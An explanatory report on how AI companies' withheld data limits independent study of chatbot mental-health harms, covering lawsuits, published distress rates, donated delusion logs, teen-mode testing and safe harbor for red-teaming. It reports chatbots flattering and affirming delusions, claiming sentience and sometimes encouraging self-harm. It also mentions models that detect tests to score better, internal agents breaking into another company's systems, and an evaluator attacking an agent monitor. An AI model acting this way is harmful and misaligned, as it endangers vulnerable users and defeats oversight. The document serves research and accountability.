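# Withheld company data and the independent study of AI harms: effects, legal and reputational motives, and precedents from other industries

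## What AI companies know about harm and who else can see it

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers of AI chatbots run their products on their own servers, so whatever a person types to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini reaches the company. The company can then study how people use the product and some of what goes wrong. Outside researchers (academics, evaluators, journalists and others who study a product without working for its maker) see small parts of this material, usually chosen by the company.

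Much of the argument about this gap concerns mental health. Nearly one-fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice in 2025, according to the November 2026 *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress. Journalists have described users who developed delusions over weeks of conversation, and families have sued over suicides. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether psychiatry should treat "AI psychosis" as a separate condition, calls the potential scale of the problem unclear. Nobody has yet published a good estimate of how often chatbots make mental health crises worse.

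### What a developer holds

Usage data are records of how people use a product, from full conversation logs to counts and summaries. Safety data are the developer's own test results, incident records, internal studies and monitoring statistics about harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of AI developers and lists what a company could show an auditor. The list includes system logs, the dashboards staff use to monitor a model's behavior, test results with their prompts and scoring rules, internal reports on experiments and incidents, user complaints, escalation threads and board minutes.

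Logs matter most for harms that develop slowly, because they can cover months of use. The best-known case is Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who began using ChatGPT regularly for homework in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, and in their *First Amended Complaint* they allege that the company's software scored every message and image for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 messages, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence. They also allege that the flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than twenty a week by April, and that Adam was spending 3.7 hours a day on ChatGPT by March.

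These are allegations. Fortune (2025) reported the 377 figure in August 2025, when the case had barely begun, and the parents had searched their son's devices after his death. So the family's lawyers probably got the scores by running the recovered messages through OpenAI's public moderation tool, which the complaint cites, rather than from OpenAI's internal files. In that case, the scores are good evidence of what OpenAI's software could detect, but weaker evidence of what anyone at the company saw at the time.

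Developers also learn by changing the product and measuring the effect. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an update to ChatGPT's default model cut the rate of replies that fell short of the company's own standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the kind of distress. OpenAI estimated this from live traffic, which outsiders could not sample.

### Levels of access

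Anyone with an account can test a chatbot, without special access, by posing as a person in distress and grading the replies. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, describes an earlier test in which Jared Moore of Stanford University and colleagues sent chatbots a series of prompts simulating mental health scenarios. The chatbots responded appropriately to suicidal thoughts 80% of the time.

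Such tests measure how often a model replies badly to messages the tester wrote. They don't show how often people in real crises receive bad replies, let alone what those people do next. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, points out a newer problem: leading models can increasingly distinguish tests from ordinary use and can adapt their behavior to score better.

Companies also publish summaries of data on real users. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. *An Echo Chamber of One* calculates that, with 800 million weekly users, these percentages amount to roughly 560,000 and 1.2 million people. The figures are very useful, but they estimate how many people in apparent crisis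 use ChatGPT, and some of those people may have been just as ill before they started using it. OpenAI has since started Signals, a recurring data series on how people in different regions and age groups use ChatGPT, but the company decides what to count there too, as it did for the October estimates.

With server-side queries, an outside researcher submits a question of their choice, the company's software runs it over the logs, and only totals or summaries come back. The Center for Humane Technology's model for this is the US Food and Drug Administration's Sentinel System, in which health records stay with the hospitals and insurers that hold them. Anthropic piloted something similar in 2026 with a Stanford lab, an Oxford lab and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It believes the resulting studies were the first public independent studies of an AI company's own usage data. Clio,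 a tool that Anthropic built for its own analysts, shows roughly how such software works. The model Claude records the topic and other attributes of each conversation, groups similar conversations, writes a description of each group that leaves out private details, and arranges the groups in a hierarchy for people to browse.

With a tool like this, a team could in principle estimate how often a chatbot goes along with a user who seems delusional, and whether it does so more as conversations lengthen. But the team would have to trust the software's labels if, as in the Anthropic pilot, it never received raw transcripts. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that restriction and puts each team's sample at about 250,000 conversations. Rarity is another difficulty, because if 0.07% of conversations showed signs of psychosis or mania, a sample of that size would contain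 only about 175 of them. The 0.07% is OpenAI's figure per user per week, not per conversation, so this calculation only gives a sense of scale.

Some researchers get data under contract. OpenAI has invited outside economists to apply for a $25,000 grant and approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. That program is for economic research, but the same arrangement could in principle be used to study harm.

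Outsiders get the deepest access when they work inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes reviews in which independent evaluators get roughly the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees. In March 2026 one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how internal models had broken into another company's systems. Even with this access, the evaluators could not query the model involved.

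Neither review dealt with users' mental health. An embedded evaluator studying that subject could read a sample of flagged conversations, under privacy rules, and measure how often the flagging software errs. Staff could explain which experiments the company ran and which it dropped. The evaluator could also look up when the product changed, which is important information that outside researchers may lack. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), a study of people who talk to AI characters on the platform Character.AI, covers more than two years. The study could not determine whether the platform had altered its moderation rules or design in that time, or how any changes had affected the chatbots' behavior.

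### What an answer would need

More access to company data will not let researchers determine whether AI worsened users' crises unless it includes a base rate, a comparison group and records over time.

The Human Line Project, a Canadian organization, has collected almost 450 stories of delusional spirals, Mills Rodrigo reports. These stories are enough to show that such spirals occur, but not to establish their base rate, which is the share of all users or conversations in which they happen. The project can't determine whether they affect one user in a thousand or one in a million because it has no count of the users who had no trouble. The stories are also subject to selection bias, meaning they don't represent all cases evenly, because people who send in their stories differ from people who don't.

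Companies have the denominator for a rate of harm, but they struggle to count the numerator because they rely on software to find the cases. OpenAI compares the task to screening for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test gives the right result for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, then among a million people it will flag 99 of the 100 who are sick and 9,999 of the 999,900 who are well. Only about one flag in a hundred is correct. OpenAI does not give its classifier's error rates in that post, so readers can't tell from it how much false positives affect the 0.07% figure. The company itself warns that a small change in how it measures can move the estimate a lot.

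Even a reliable count of crises would not show what role the chatbot played in them. Unwell people may turn to a chatbot because they are unwell, and some may be better off for it. To measure the chatbot's effect, a researcher needs a comparison group of similar people who used the product less or used a different version. A developer that gives an update to a random part of its users creates such a group with little extra effort. Academics can recruit volunteers for their own trials, but at a rate of 0.07%, a trial with 1,000 ordinary users would include, on average, less than one person with signs of psychosis or mania in any given week. OpenAI's 65% to 80% improvement does come from comparing versions, but it compares replies graded against OpenAI's guidelines, not how users fared.

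If someone chats with an AI for four hours a day and is in crisis, either the heavy use or the crisis could have come first. *The Rise of AI Companions* measured users at a single point in time and states that it therefore cannot establish cause. Following people for months would help, but *Long-term Measurements* (2026) notes that private corporations own the vast majority of naturally occurring long-term chat data, and that the public cannot study it. OpenAI's published rates also lack earlier data for comparison. Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, objected that the company gave its figures without those of earlier months, as quoted in the newsletter Deepfake Watch. Without the earlier figures, readers cannot tell whether things are getting better or worse.

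Logs also stop when the chat ends. A user who goes silent may have recovered, moved to a rival product, or died, and the developer will often not know which. A full account of harm would require joining the logs to health records or follow-up surveys, with the users' consent. The companies probably don't have that account either, but they do have the logs, which are the hardest part of it to replace.

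### The dispute over disclosure

A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal emails and studies that no researcher would get by asking. This happens during discovery, the stage in which each side must give the other relevant documents. The documents go to the opposing lawyers, though, and a judge may keep them from the public.

Attorney-client privilege keeps confidential communications between clients and lawyers out of discovery when they are made to seek or give legal advice. It does not protect the underlying facts, so an employee cannot make a chat log privileged by forwarding it to a lawyer.

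Critics hold that a company cannot be the only judge of its own product. Brundage and colleagues point to the poor record of companies in other industries "checking their own homework". Adler, quoted in Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*, expects companies to favor material that reflects well on them. In Guo's *We still don't know how people are really using AI*, the Stanford researcher Anka Reuel says "there is no independent source to corroborate" usage reports from OpenAI and Anthropic. Georgetown Law (2025) found that OpenAI had described little of the method behind its mental health figures and had not committed to regular updates. The Center for Humane Technology, which advised the Raine family's legal team, adds that partnerships with companies don't solve the problem, because researchers must trust that the data are complete and may hesitate to publish unflattering findings if their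 next project depends on the company's goodwill.

Companies have reasons for caution, several of which some of their critics accept. People tell chatbots things they would not want a stranger to read, even with their names removed. Publishing how a safeguard works can help people get around it, and Brundage and colleagues agree that many safety and security details are legitimately confidential. Charnock and colleagues expect developers to worry that on-site evaluators will come across trade secrets, sometimes by accident, or uncover improprieties that damage the company's reputation or expose it to legal claims. Figures on rare events are also easy to misread. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI stresses that the lawsuits involve private information and that first filings often leave out relevant circumstances, and it asks the public to reserve judgment until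 the facts emerge in court.

A company can fail to study a harm, fail to publish a finding, or fail to grant access. These are different acts, though both sides tend to group them under "transparency."

A company that has not studied a harm has no findings about it to withhold. Until October 2025, OpenAI's standard safety tests for new models did not cover emotional reliance on the chatbot, or mental health emergencies other than suicide and self-harm. OpenAI then announced that it would add both. It had already done research on emotional reliance, but had not routinely tested new models for it.

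When a company does not publish a finding, its staff know something that users don't. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) recommends that companies commit to publishing the results of safety experiments whatever the outcome. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a company had anything to publish. OpenAI may have had crisis rates for earlier months in 2025 and left them out, or it may never have calculated them.

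A company can publish regular reports and still refuse outsiders access to the underlying records. The same paper therefore includes a separate request for anonymized records of harmful cases and of borderline ones, in which the usage looked worrying but no reported harm followed. Researchers need the borderline cases to work out which warning signs predict harm.

Withholding research and never doing it call for different remedies. A duty to publish would not produce a study that nobody ran, and could give a company a reason not to run it. Access to company data would let outsiders run the study themselves. Through discovery, a plaintiff can obtain a company's unpublished research, but only if the company did the research in the first place.

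## Research done without company data

Users can donate their chat logs to researchers whether or not the company cooperates. Some of the most detailed public evidence on chatbots and delusions comes from 19 people who did so. Jared Moore tested chatbots with invented prompts in 2025 and became convinced that simulations weren't enough, Mills Rodrigo reports. Moore and his colleagues then turned to data donation.

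### Donated logs

From September 2025 to January 2026, the team advertised for people who felt a chatbot had harmed them psychologically. The Human Line Project passed on more logs with the users' consent, and journalists referred some participants whose stories they had already investigated. The usable logs contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI helped fund the work with a gift and free use of its models, but the logs came from users.

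*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* introduces 28 codes for what a message does, such as claiming to be sentient or expressing suicidal thoughts. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to apply the codes to every message, then rated 560 messages themselves. Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 77.9% of the time, which is good enough for identifying broad patterns but not small differences.

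The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages, and claimed or implied that they were sentient in 21.2%. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%, or about seven. One participant died by suicide while messaging with the chatbot. The results on violence are harder to use because the paper gives the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged violent thoughts as a third in two places and as 17% in another.

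Logs like these are good evidence of how a conversation develops, which a count of crises would not reveal. One participant, for example, began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe that it was a sentient version of a character.

The logs are much weaker evidence of how delusional conversations differ from ordinary ones. The team had no ordinary conversations for comparison, and it dropped logs that showed no sign of delusion. It therefore could not tell whether GPT-4o attributed grand significance to users just as often in ordinary conversations.

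WildChat, a large, free collection of conversations that users agreed to share, is an imperfect source for the missing comparison. The Center for Humane Technology points out that much of it involves obsolete models, that researchers can't be sure where the data came from, and that people eager to publish their chats may be unusual. If GPT-4o flattered the 19 participants more than an older model flattered WildChat's users, the difference could come from the model, the users or both.

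### Who drives the delusion

The chatbots may have drawn these users deeper into delusion, or they may have gone along with beliefs that would have grown anyway. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, returned to the 19 participants' logs to find out. An experiment that tried to make people delusional would be unethical, so they relied on the order of the messages. Their model of a user's next message has roughly this form:

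log-odds of endorsing a delusion = baseline + *a* × (the chatbot's recent delusional messages) + *b* × (the user's own recent delusional messages)

The model gives each message less weight with every turn and estimates how fast that weight fades. A matching equation covers the chatbot's messages. When the team removed the chatbot's influence on the user from the model, it fitted the logs far worse. The test statistic for the difference was 2,988, and a value above 8 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

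Users' immediate effect on the chatbot was stronger than its effect on them, at 5.68 on the log-odds scale against 1.25. But the users' effect halved in 0.46 turns and the chatbot's in 0.81, so the chatbot's was larger after about two turns. The largest effect overall was the chatbot's on itself. Its earlier delusional messages raised the log-odds of another one by 1.09 on average, roughly tripling the odds. Mehta and colleagues therefore recommend testing whether a chatbot can recover after endorsing a delusion, as well as whether it avoids endorsing one. A developer could act on this advice without knowing how common delusional spirals are.

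This method, known as Granger causality, shows that the chatbot's messages help predict the user's later messages, but it does not prove that they cause them, as Mehta and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a user is becoming manic and starts writing in ways that the labeling software doesn't yet count as delusional. The chatbot elaborates on the theme, and then the user states the belief outright. The user might have done so without the chatbot. The software made enough mistakes for this to matter. By the human raters' judgment, about a third of the user messages it labeled delusional were not, and it missed a fifth of those that were.

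Some researchers study the causes of harm without any chat logs. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates a user who updates beliefs exactly by the rules of probability while talking to a chatbot built to agree. Even this ideal reasoner can spiral into a false belief. Limiting the chatbot to true statements doesn't reliably prevent this, because it can still select only facts that support what the user already suspects. The simulation shows that agreement alone could cause a spiral, but not how often this happens to real people, who also have friends, doctors and other sources of information.

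Outside researchers can run experiments when they expect the chatbot to help. Moore's team cites a randomized trial in which US adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders used a therapy chatbot, and their symptoms fell significantly compared with those of a waiting-list group. Ethics boards are unlikely to approve a trial designed to produce delusions. So without company data, academics can establish benefits by experiment much more easily than severe harms.

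### Counting cases without a denominator

The Human Line Project's collection of almost 450 stories is broader than the Stanford-led studies. Etienne Brisson founded the project after his uncle became convinced that ChatGPT was sentient and began cutting off relatives. Submissions have come from 31 countries, and more are about men than women. Brisson told Mills Rodrigo that only about 5% of the conversations began with someone seeking therapy. In separate interviews with nine people who had been through delusional spirals, more than half had first used the chatbot for productivity and practical work. If this pattern holds more widely, safeguards designed only for therapy chatbots would miss most cases.

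The collection is very weak evidence of how common such cases are. If the 450 reports are one in ten of all cases, there have been 4,500 cases, or about one for every 200,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users. If they are one in 10,000, there have been 4.5 million, or about one for every 200 users. These fractions are rough, since some cases involve other chatbots. The stories give no reason to prefer either estimate, but a regulator might reasonably respond to the lower one with better warnings and treat the higher one as a public health emergency.

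Collecting more stories would not show whether delusions are becoming more common. If the project had 900 stories next year, the increase could come from more delusions, more press coverage or more people having heard of the project. Most of the submissions involve ChatGPT, but this is weak evidence that it is more dangerous than Claude, because it also has far more users.

General counts of AI incidents have the same weakness. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) cites Stanford's AI Index, which recorded 149 incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. Williams and Scurrell consider these severe underestimates, because companies have commercial reasons to stay quiet and the law requires reports only above high thresholds. They may well be right that the true totals are much higher. But AI use grew enormously over those years, so the number of incidents per user could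 have fallen even as the recorded total more than doubled.

Medical records could help, because a health service knows how many patients it has. Olsen and colleagues, whose study Moore's team summarizes, reviewed a large sample of psychiatrists' case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. However, the records cover only people in psychiatric care and mention chatbots only if the subject came up. Clinicians who don't ask about AI use are "flying blind," says Shaddy Saba, a social worker at New York University quoted by Mills Rodrigo.

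### Surveys

Surveys count everyone who was asked, so they give outsiders a fairly good idea of what share of people use chatbots for emotional support. In nationally representative surveys cited by Moore's team, 24% of US adults reported using chatbots for mental health and 16% for social companionship. In a panel of more than 1,000 people aged 13 to 21, 13.1% had sought mental health advice from generative AI. Among those aged 18 to 21, the share was 22.2%.

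The results depend heavily on the question asked. Common Sense Media (2025), an advocacy group for children's media, reported that three in four teenagers use AI for companionship, a category that it says includes emotional and mental health support. This figure and the 13.1% can both be right, because asking a chatbot for advice about depression is much narrower than using it for company.

Surveys are worse at measuring harm. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence, so someone who has one probably won't report it as a delusion. People who have died can't answer. Studying rare harms also requires large samples. At the 0.07% rate OpenAI reported, a survey would need about 143,000 ChatGPT users to include 100 with possible signs of psychosis or mania.

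### Simulated users

Researchers can study rare situations more cheaply by simulating users. For a 2025 test of chatbots, Moore and colleagues identified what good therapists do, such as treating patients without stigma and not enabling suicidal thoughts. The chatbots did significantly worse than human therapists given the same scenarios, especially when a prompt suggested delusion. When one simulated user mentioned losing a job and asked about tall bridges in New York, GPT-4o expressed sympathy and then listed some.

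Later tests used longer conversations and tried to imitate particular kinds of users. The campaign group CCDH posed as three 13-year-olds for *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* and obtained a suicide plan from ChatGPT within 65 minutes. Common Sense Media and a Stanford laboratory tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI in 2025. They found that the chatbots had improved at handling explicit talk of suicide but consistently missed other mental health conditions.

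A single bad reply proves that a safeguard can fail, and a company can't dismiss it by pointing to average performance. But a test can't show how closely the invented user resembles real ones. Many evaluations now use a second AI to play the user, and the Center for Humane Technology notes that checking whether these conversations are realistic requires a large set of real ones. Donated logs partly solve this problem. Mehta and colleagues suggest replaying real delusional conversations to new models, or training simulated users on them. But the logs come from only 19 people, all of whom had already come to harm and chosen to report it, and the simulated users would resemble them.

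### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, which adds protections to accounts known or suspected to belong to people aged 13 to 17. Common Sense Media had spent part of the summer testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts, so it could repeat the same prompts after the launch. In October, its testing arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute, published *ChatGPT for Teens*, a report based on more than 4,000 prompts, about half from before the launch and half from after. The report rates ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for anyone under 18.

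Three psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts warranted a crisis resource, meaning a hotline, a named kind of professional or general medical help. After teen mode launched, ChatGPT failed to offer any such resource in more than a quarter of these cases. According to *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), Common Sense Media's own account of the work, the share of responses that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%. However, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult, and it refused sexual roleplay.

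The testers also tried to trigger the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents. They created more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account, and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for between five minutes and an hour, but no alert arrived. Four alerts arrived during the wider testing, all for accounts with weeks of conversation about sensitive topics. The institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

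OpenAI said that the testing did not accurately reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Fried (2026), in *Not safe for kids*, reports several specific objections:

- Parent and teen accounts can take several hours to finish linking, and much of the alert testing took place before that.
- OpenAI's software for estimating a user's age can take up to two weeks, and it uses several signals rather than simply accepting what the user says.
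- OpenAI's own larger-scale data show an increase in hotline resources displayed to users under 18 during the period studied.

The linking delay is a serious objection to the institute's inference. Accounts with weeks of history had presumably been linked for a long time, so the delay alone could explain why they produced alerts and the new accounts didn't. The institute replies that testers had linked some of the new accounts more than three hours beforehand, and these produced no alerts either. It learned of the three-hour figure only when OpenAI reviewed a draft, and OpenAI updated its help page afterward.

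Anyone could settle much of this without company data by linking new accounts, waiting a day and repeating the conversations. The institute could also break down its existing results by how long each pair of accounts had been linked. OpenAI could check its records for each test account to see whether its software flagged the conversation and, if so, why no alert went out. OpenAI's explanation is right if the software flagged the conversations and the incomplete link blocked the alerts. If the software never flagged them, parents would have received no alert however long the accounts had been linked.

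An outsider could also settle the argument about age estimation by running a test for more than two weeks. Fowler says testers spent a week using adult accounts to send ChatGPT roughly 1,000 prompts with signs that the user was a teenager, and it never moved the accounts to the teen version. That result is consistent with a process that takes up to two weeks. A week may still be too long to leave a 13-year-old on the adult version, but that is an objection to the design, not evidence that age estimation fails.

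Only OpenAI can resolve the disagreement about hotlines. Its reported increase and the institute's reported decrease could both be true. For example, if teenagers had 1,000 conversations that called for a hotline before the launch and 2,000 afterward, and the share in which ChatGPT named one fell from 33% to 23%, the number of conversations with a hotline would still rise from 330 to 460. The launch itself could produce such a rise if OpenAI moved more accounts into the under-18 group.

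To answer the institute, OpenAI would need to publish the share of crisis conversations in which it displayed a hotline, before and after August 18. It would have to use the same definition of a crisis in both periods and count the same users, or at least adjust for the change. It should also say whether "displayed" means that the chatbot named the hotline in its reply or a separate notice appeared on the screen. Independent clinicians could then check a sample of the conversations, including some that the software had not flagged.

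The institute's study has weaknesses of its own. The institute tested the two versions one after the other, so a change in the underlying model could explain some of the difference. It also did not measure how consistently its scorers agreed. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it evaluates, according to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026). This is less of a concern than it might seem, because the organization still gave ChatGPT its worst rating.

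### Terms of service and suspended accounts

Testers who use ordinary accounts need the company to let them keep those accounts. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found that leading developers' terms of service prohibited much of the work that reveals flaws, such as getting around a model's safeguards. A company could close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or sue. To the group's knowledge, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist investigating whether the generator's images plagiarized existing work.

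It is hard to tell how much research this prevented. Longpre and colleagues relied on informal discussions among themselves and their peers, which they note leave out people who were too worried to start. They also say that OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. Still, they describe researchers choosing less sensitive topics and sharing findings only with close contacts. A researcher who poses as a suicidal teenager for weeks also has reason to worry, because a company's safety software ought to detect such an account.

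The group proposed a safe harbor, a promise not to penalize people who act in good faith within set rules. Companies would agree not to sue researchers who respected users' privacy, reported flaws promptly and kept dangerous details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. They would also agree not to suspend those researchers' accounts, and to offer a transparent appeal if they suspended one by mistake. Universities or other trusted institutions could vouch for researchers in advance. The group insisted that a company should not be the only judge of good faith, which Meta's and Anthropic's policies then allowed it to be.

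Before the proposal was published, OpenAI read an early draft and extended its protection for security researchers to "academic model safety research," though the limits remained unclear. Since then, the more visible change has been in invited access, including Anthropic's 2026 pilot and OpenAI's data grants for economists. Invited researchers can see records that a safe harbor would not open to them. But the company chooses whom to invite, and a safe harbor matters most to critics it would not invite.

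A well-known organization may not need much protection, but a graduate student with one account and no lawyer is in a weaker position. Common Sense Media sent ChatGPT hundreds of prompts about mental health crises, and OpenAI responded in part by checking a draft of the report for errors.

### How far outsiders can get

Part of the gap comes from a lack of money and organization, which outsiders could in principle fix. The Center for Humane Technology proposes large-scale data donation and mentions UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers. If half a million ChatGPT users agreed to share their future chats, about 350 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in any given week, at the 0.07% rate OpenAI reported. Researchers could compare them with the other volunteers, check whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first, and ask for access to their medical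 records. Volunteers would still differ from other users, and the project would take years to build.

For now, the lack of company data somewhat hinders research on how chatbots behave, but it severely hinders research on how many people they harm. Testers with ordinary accounts found failures in ChatGPT for Teens within weeks of its launch, and 19 people's logs were enough for researchers to suggest a new kind of safety test. A developer could start studying how many people are harmed with the logs it already has, while outsiders can't yet say whether the Human Line Project has heard from one in ten of those affected or one in 10,000.

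## What companies publish about their users and systems

In one blog post in October 2025, OpenAI voluntarily published estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania and that 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Outsiders could not have produced these estimates and cannot check them.

### OpenAI's distress figures

OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation. Outside experts reviewed the definitions, and the company used software to find matching conversations in ordinary traffic. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users belong to more than one group, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

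OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.01% of messages. If the users who show these signs send about as many messages as everyone else, roughly one in seven of their messages contains them. Because OpenAI rounded the 0.01%, the share could be from about one in fourteen to one in five. It would be lower if these users send far more messages than average.

A weekly rate doesn't show how many people are affected over a year. If the same 560,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users showed signs every week, the yearly total would be 560,000, but it would be about 29 million if they were different people each week. The true figure is surely in between, and OpenAI could narrow the range by checking how many of one week's flagged users it had flagged before.

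OpenAI's February 2026 update on its mental health work gave no new distress rates. By October, ChatGPT had 1.2 billion users, according to the company's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. At the old rate, 840,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. But OpenAI has released new models since measuring that rate, and newer users may differ from earlier ones, so I would treat that number as little better than a guess.

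The post gives several measures of the October update's effect, with very different results. For difficult mental health conversations, OpenAI estimated that unsatisfactory replies in live traffic fell by 65% compared with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who rated replies found 39% fewer unsatisfactory ones than with GPT-4o, an older model. On an automated test of more than 1,000 hard conversations, the share of unsatisfactory replies fell from 73% to 8%, a drop of 89% that OpenAI, to its credit, did not put in its headline.

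The 89% may well be inflated. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explains that the company built its new mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If the older model in the comparison helped determine which cases went into the test, the new model would look better even if the two were equally capable overall. OpenAI warns that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary traffic, but this kind of selection can also distort the comparison between models.

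### Why outsiders can't check a rate

Suppose that 0.07% of a company's users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that its detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else. Among a million users, the detector catches 560 of the 700 who show signs and wrongly flags about 500 of the other 999,300. The company then publishes a rate of 0.106%, about one and a half times the true rate, and about 47% of the 1,060 flagged users show no signs.

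Readers face this problem in reverse, because they know the published rate and want the true one. If *r* is the published rate, *s* the share of real cases that the detector catches, and *f* the share of everyone else that it wrongly flags, then:

true rate = (*r* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Four different detectors could all produce a published rate of 0.07%:

| Real cases caught | Others wrongly flagged | True rate | People, out of 800 million |
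|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.05% | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| 40% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 400,000 |
| 80% | 0.01% | 0.075% | 600,000 |
| 40% | 0.01% | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

These detectors are invented, and OpenAI may already correct its estimates for such errors. The post doesn't say whether it does.

Errors also make trends hard to interpret. If the true rate in the first example halved, the published rate would fall by only 26%, because the 500 false flags would remain. If the company instead improved its detector so that it wrongly flagged 0.03% of other users, the published rate would fall by 19% with no change in anyone's mental health. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be directly comparable to past ones. A company could show the effect of a detector change by running the old and new detectors on the same week of traffic and publishing both results.

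To test a published rate, outsiders would need the written definition, the dates, the number of users examined and the rule for deciding when a user counts. The counting rule matters because it can make heavy users look more troubled than light users even if they aren't. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one message in 100,000, and a single flag is enough to count the user. Someone who sends 10 messages a week then has a 0.01% chance of being counted by mistake that week, and someone who sends 1,000 has a chance of about 1%.

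Outsiders would also need the detector's error rates. Independent clinicians could estimate these by reading conversations from a random sample of flagged and unflagged users inside the company's systems. The company would publish only the counts and would not have to release any transcripts. Measuring how often flags are false would be fairly easy. In the example, reading 500 flagged cases would be enough to estimate the 47% to within about four percentage points.

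Finding the missed cases is much harder. The detector misses 140 people per million, so clinicians would have to review about 700,000 unflagged users to find 100 of them. They could save a lot of work by reviewing mainly users who scored just below the cutoff, plus a smaller random sample of the rest. Some uncertainty would still remain, because clinicians disagree. OpenAI's experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable, and they might do no better at judging from a chat whether someone is manic.

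### Figures on ordinary use

Companies also publish figures on what people use chatbots for. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used software to classify a large sample of ChatGPT messages and found that 1.9% concerned relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% games and role-play. People were sending ChatGPT about 18 billion messages a week, so the first share amounts to about 340 million of them. The sample left out users who said they were under 18.

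In *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025), Anthropic classified conversations with Claude using Clio, its privacy-preserving analysis tool. It found that 2.9% were emotional or personal, and that companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. This doesn't show that people turn to Claude for support more than to ChatGPT, because Anthropic counted conversations while the ChatGPT study counted messages, and Anthropic's category included coaching.

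Clio covered people who used Anthropic's own app, but *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) points out that it left out those who reached Claude through another company's product. Its results would not have included a companion app built on Claude, for example.

Both studies sort conversations by topic, so they are good evidence of how people use chatbots but weak on harm. A delusional spiral can begin with fiction or practical work, and a topic classifier could label much of the spiral as writing, science or practical advice.

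OpenAI's *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find unanticipated failures by starting from users' reactions to ChatGPT instead of from topics. This is a promising way to learn from logs, and outsiders can't do it at scale. It is probably less useful for detecting delusions, because a user who is pleased to be told they have a cosmic mission has no reason to complain.

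OpenAI published its first report on teenagers on October 7, 2026, seven weeks after launching ChatGPT for Teens. On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* had welcomed the company's commitments and asked for evidence that they worked. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), the report's main figures are that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average and that less than 2% use it for more than three hours straight.

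The average is a poor measure of use by the teenagers most at risk, because someone who used ChatGPT for hours a day, as Adam Raine allegedly did, would barely change an average over millions of users. The 2% figure is more informative, but its meaning depends on the period it covers, which the article doesn't give. If 2% of teenagers used ChatGPT for three hours on a typical day, they would account for at least 3.6 minutes of a 15-minute average, or about a quarter of all the time teenagers spend on it. If 2% had done so only once in seven weeks, that would be much less worrying.

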